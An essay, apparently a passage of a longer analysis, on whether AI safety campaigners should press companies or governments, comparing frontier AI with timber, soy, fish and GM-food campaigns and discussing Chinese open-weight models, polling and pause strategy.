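Supporters of using both routes would expect this from companies that have already accepted some limits. Denicolò's model suggests giving more weight to a company's sacrifices than to essays, and by that test Anthropic's evidence is mixed. Its six-week delay was a large sacrifice in a race where, Amodei says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But its trial wait before using a new model in research to improve later ones is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose. That is consistent with his argument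 that companies cannot go far alone. OpenAI's position is harder to judge, because Brockman had also helped to fund a campaign against state AI laws.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. If audits and risk assessments cost $30 million a year, for example, they would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with $30 billion in revenue and half from one with $60 million. Sacks added that such rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

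A law could avoid most of this by covering only the largest developers, as California's does. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting smaller developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves their models outside the law.

Other details of the plan fit Sacks's accusation poorly. A company seeking protection would probably want one weak federal law to replace state laws, and immunity from lawsuits if it complied. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes both. He says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company that has been careless. Anthropic may still gain from the law, but a rule that helps one company can also make the public safer.

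European campaigns against genetically modified food offer a precedent for combining the routes. In 1997 several governments began banning crops that the European Union had approved, and over the next two years the big British supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients. In June 1999 the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops. The supermarkets acted after the first bans, so they reinforced a trend towards regulation but did not start it. They also lost little by dropping the ingredients, because shoppers gained little from them, whereas many people would miss better AI.

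### How AI differs from timber, soy and fish

Environmental campaigns are a better guide to some AI demands than to others. The table compares the industries on features that affected the success of those campaigns.

| Feature | Timber | Soy | Fish | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of producers | Many loggers, few large retailers | Many growers, few large traders | Many boats, a few governments setting quotas | A handful of developers |
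| Dependence on brands | High for retailers, low for loggers | Low for traders, higher for their customers | High for retailers, low for boats | High for consumer apps, low for free models |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Yes, with audits and tracing | Yes, with satellites and a land register | Partly, from catch records and stock surveys | Only with access to the company |
| Substitutes outside the rule | Other buyers and forests | Other traders and the Cerrado | Other countries' fleets | Other developers and open-weight models |
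| Is late correction possible? | Slowly, and over centuries for ancient forest | Slowly | Often, if boats catch less | Doubtful |

The small number of AI developers helps both private campaigns and public regulation. Environmental campaigners pressed Home Depot because they could not reach thousands of loggers, but AI safety campaigners can protest at the offices of nearly every American frontier developer in one day. A regulator would also have few companies to inspect.

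AI developers with popular apps have brands to protect, but their customers have fewer good alternatives than timber buyers had. A shopper who refused old-growth cedar could buy second-growth pine, which did less damage, whereas people who leave ChatGPT mostly go to another frontier developer.

Checking whether a company has kept its promise is much harder in AI than it was in Brazil, where anyone could compare a soy field with a public map of cleared forest. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what a company is training inside. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had waited 14 days before using a new model in its research. METR's staff inside the company might be able to, so access for evaluators is worth winning before any promise that depends on it.

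Delay and weak promises are both more dangerous when the harm may be permanent. Home Depot took more than 24 years to replace its vague promise with a list of places, and a forest can partly regrow in that time. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and some researchers fear that humans could not regain control of a sufficiently capable AI system. Campaigners who share that fear have reason to accept quick concessions from companies, but less reason than forest campaigners to accept vague concessions and tighten them later.

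### Chinese models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies already use them widely. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published an investigation of this use with the House Select Committee on China. Their Republican chairmen were mainly worried about security and dependence on China, but the findings also show how easily a business could replace an American model that a campaign or law had restricted.

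Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

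That also weakens a market campaign. Campaigners could press Airbnb and DoorDash, which have brands to protect, as they pressed Home Depot. But a logging company lost a sale when Home Depot refused cedar, whereas Alibaba would lose no payment if Airbnb stopped using Qwen. The campaign might make Airbnb's own service safer without giving Alibaba much reason to change how it trains models.

A national law would avoid only part of this problem. Congress could forbid every American company to use certain models, including companies that no boycott could hurt. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. But Congress cannot regulate training in China or delete copies that people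 have already downloaded. The EU can influence Brazilian soy growers because they want to sell to Europe. A developer that gives its model away has less to lose from being shut out of a market, though it may hope to earn money from users later.

Governments do control exports of advanced chips, which Chinese developers also need. Amodei's September plan included keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China, and he now backs three bills in Congress, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz. Campaigners against logging had no comparable way to limit a foreign producer's access to equipment.

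How much a pause in the United States would achieve depends on how quickly others catch up. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and improve at the same rate as American ones. If American developers stop for a year, Chinese models reach the American level after six months and are six months past it by the end of the year. The most advanced model in the world is then six months behind where it would have been, instead of twelve. A wait of 60 to 90 days would end before the Chinese developers caught up.

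The leakage would be smaller if the committees are right that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers who learn by copying would slow down when they had nothing new to copy. But a pause would do little about criminals who misuse models already available, which can be dangerous even if they aren't the most advanced.

### What people say about public and private AI rules

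Americans prefer government rules for AI to company rules when asked to choose between them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It found that 62 per cent chose government-led safety standards and 24 per cent chose company-led ones. For the most capable models, 65 per cent preferred required government review and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in online panels and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, far smaller than either gap.

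The preference looks weaker when people weigh it against other features of a rule. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies ran them, and whether they were national or international. People's choices between the proposals show how much each feature mattered to them.

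In a survey about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, putting safety first raised the chance that someone would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, while government control raised it by only about 3. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government control, Brazilians slightly preferred company control, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Overall, people had no clear preference about who should control AI in the workplace. The survey did not cover the training of frontier models, where opinion may differ.

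A choice between government and companies can also leave out the options people prefer. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) gave 2,000 American adults six options for managing powerful AI. Respondents most favoured multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business, ahead of the US government or a private company alone.

None of this evidence tests crowding out. A voter may prefer a law to a promise and still want the law less after hearing that companies have promised. Suppose support for a law falls from 78 to 70 per cent when people learn of the White House accord. Most people could still choose government-led standards over company-led ones, so the institute's question would not reveal the fall. Lundgren and Tallberg varied who would run a future scheme, not whether companies had already acted. Both surveys also took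 place before the accord.

A proper test would repeat the earlier crowding-out experiments with the accord as the voluntary step. It would need a large sample, because a survey of 1,000 people split into two groups could easily miss a fall of 5 points.

### Where a regulator is ready to act

Egorov and Harstad's model implies that campaigners should press companies where no regulator is active, and should not let a voluntary promise delay an active regulator. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of the most powerful models since August 2026. Campaigners in Europe should therefore press the Commission to enforce the rules on testing and incident reports, and not ease off in return for a company's promise. The same advice applies in California, which has a transparency law and is suing OpenAI.

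The federal government is closer to the model's other case. Sacks has called fears about AI "a panic" and says that safety is up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Company concessions are worth more in these conditions, which may not last. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and the White House was considering whether to make its accord binding, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. Campaigners could support the accord while asking for a date by which its terms become law, so that officials have less excuse to wait.

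The model fits AI imperfectly because it has only one firm, which can end the harm by changing its own practice. If OpenAI stopped training new models, Google and Anthropic could continue. A regulator may also act on one demand but not another. For example, the European rules require testing but don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

### Matching demands to routes

Disclosure and outside testing are the demands best suited to company campaigns. They cost little compared with a developer's revenue, do not require it to fall behind competitors, and give outsiders the information they need to check other promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access, so campaigners can cite the better terms and ask competitors to match them. If there is no agreement yet on the right tests, a company can still promise to run whatever tests a named independent body later approves.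 Chicken-welfare campaigners won similar promises while researchers were still working out which breeds suffered least. A law should follow, because a company can withdraw an evaluator's access.

Limits on AI training need a law from the start. A company that accepts them alone has no clear bound on its losses, and outsiders cannot verify compliance without inside access. Company campaigns can still help by winning short delays, which show officials what a rule would cost, and by asking companies to lobby for the law they say they want. A delay of two or three months is a more realistic aim for national law than a long pause, because foreign developers would have less time to catch up.

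Only governments can deliver an international pause. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Campaigners who want Anthropic to push for a pause would therefore have to change his mind. Companies could more easily support a global pact to keep humans in control, of the kind that Hassabis endorsed, but such a pact would not necessarily include a pause.

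The mackerel dispute is a discouraging precedent, since governments kept overfishing a shared stock even after retailers and fishing companies asked them to reach an agreement. An AI pause would depend mainly on two governments, which should make bargaining simpler, and Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese participants preferred national rules for AI, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. Public opinion is therefore not yet pushing either government towards a treaty.
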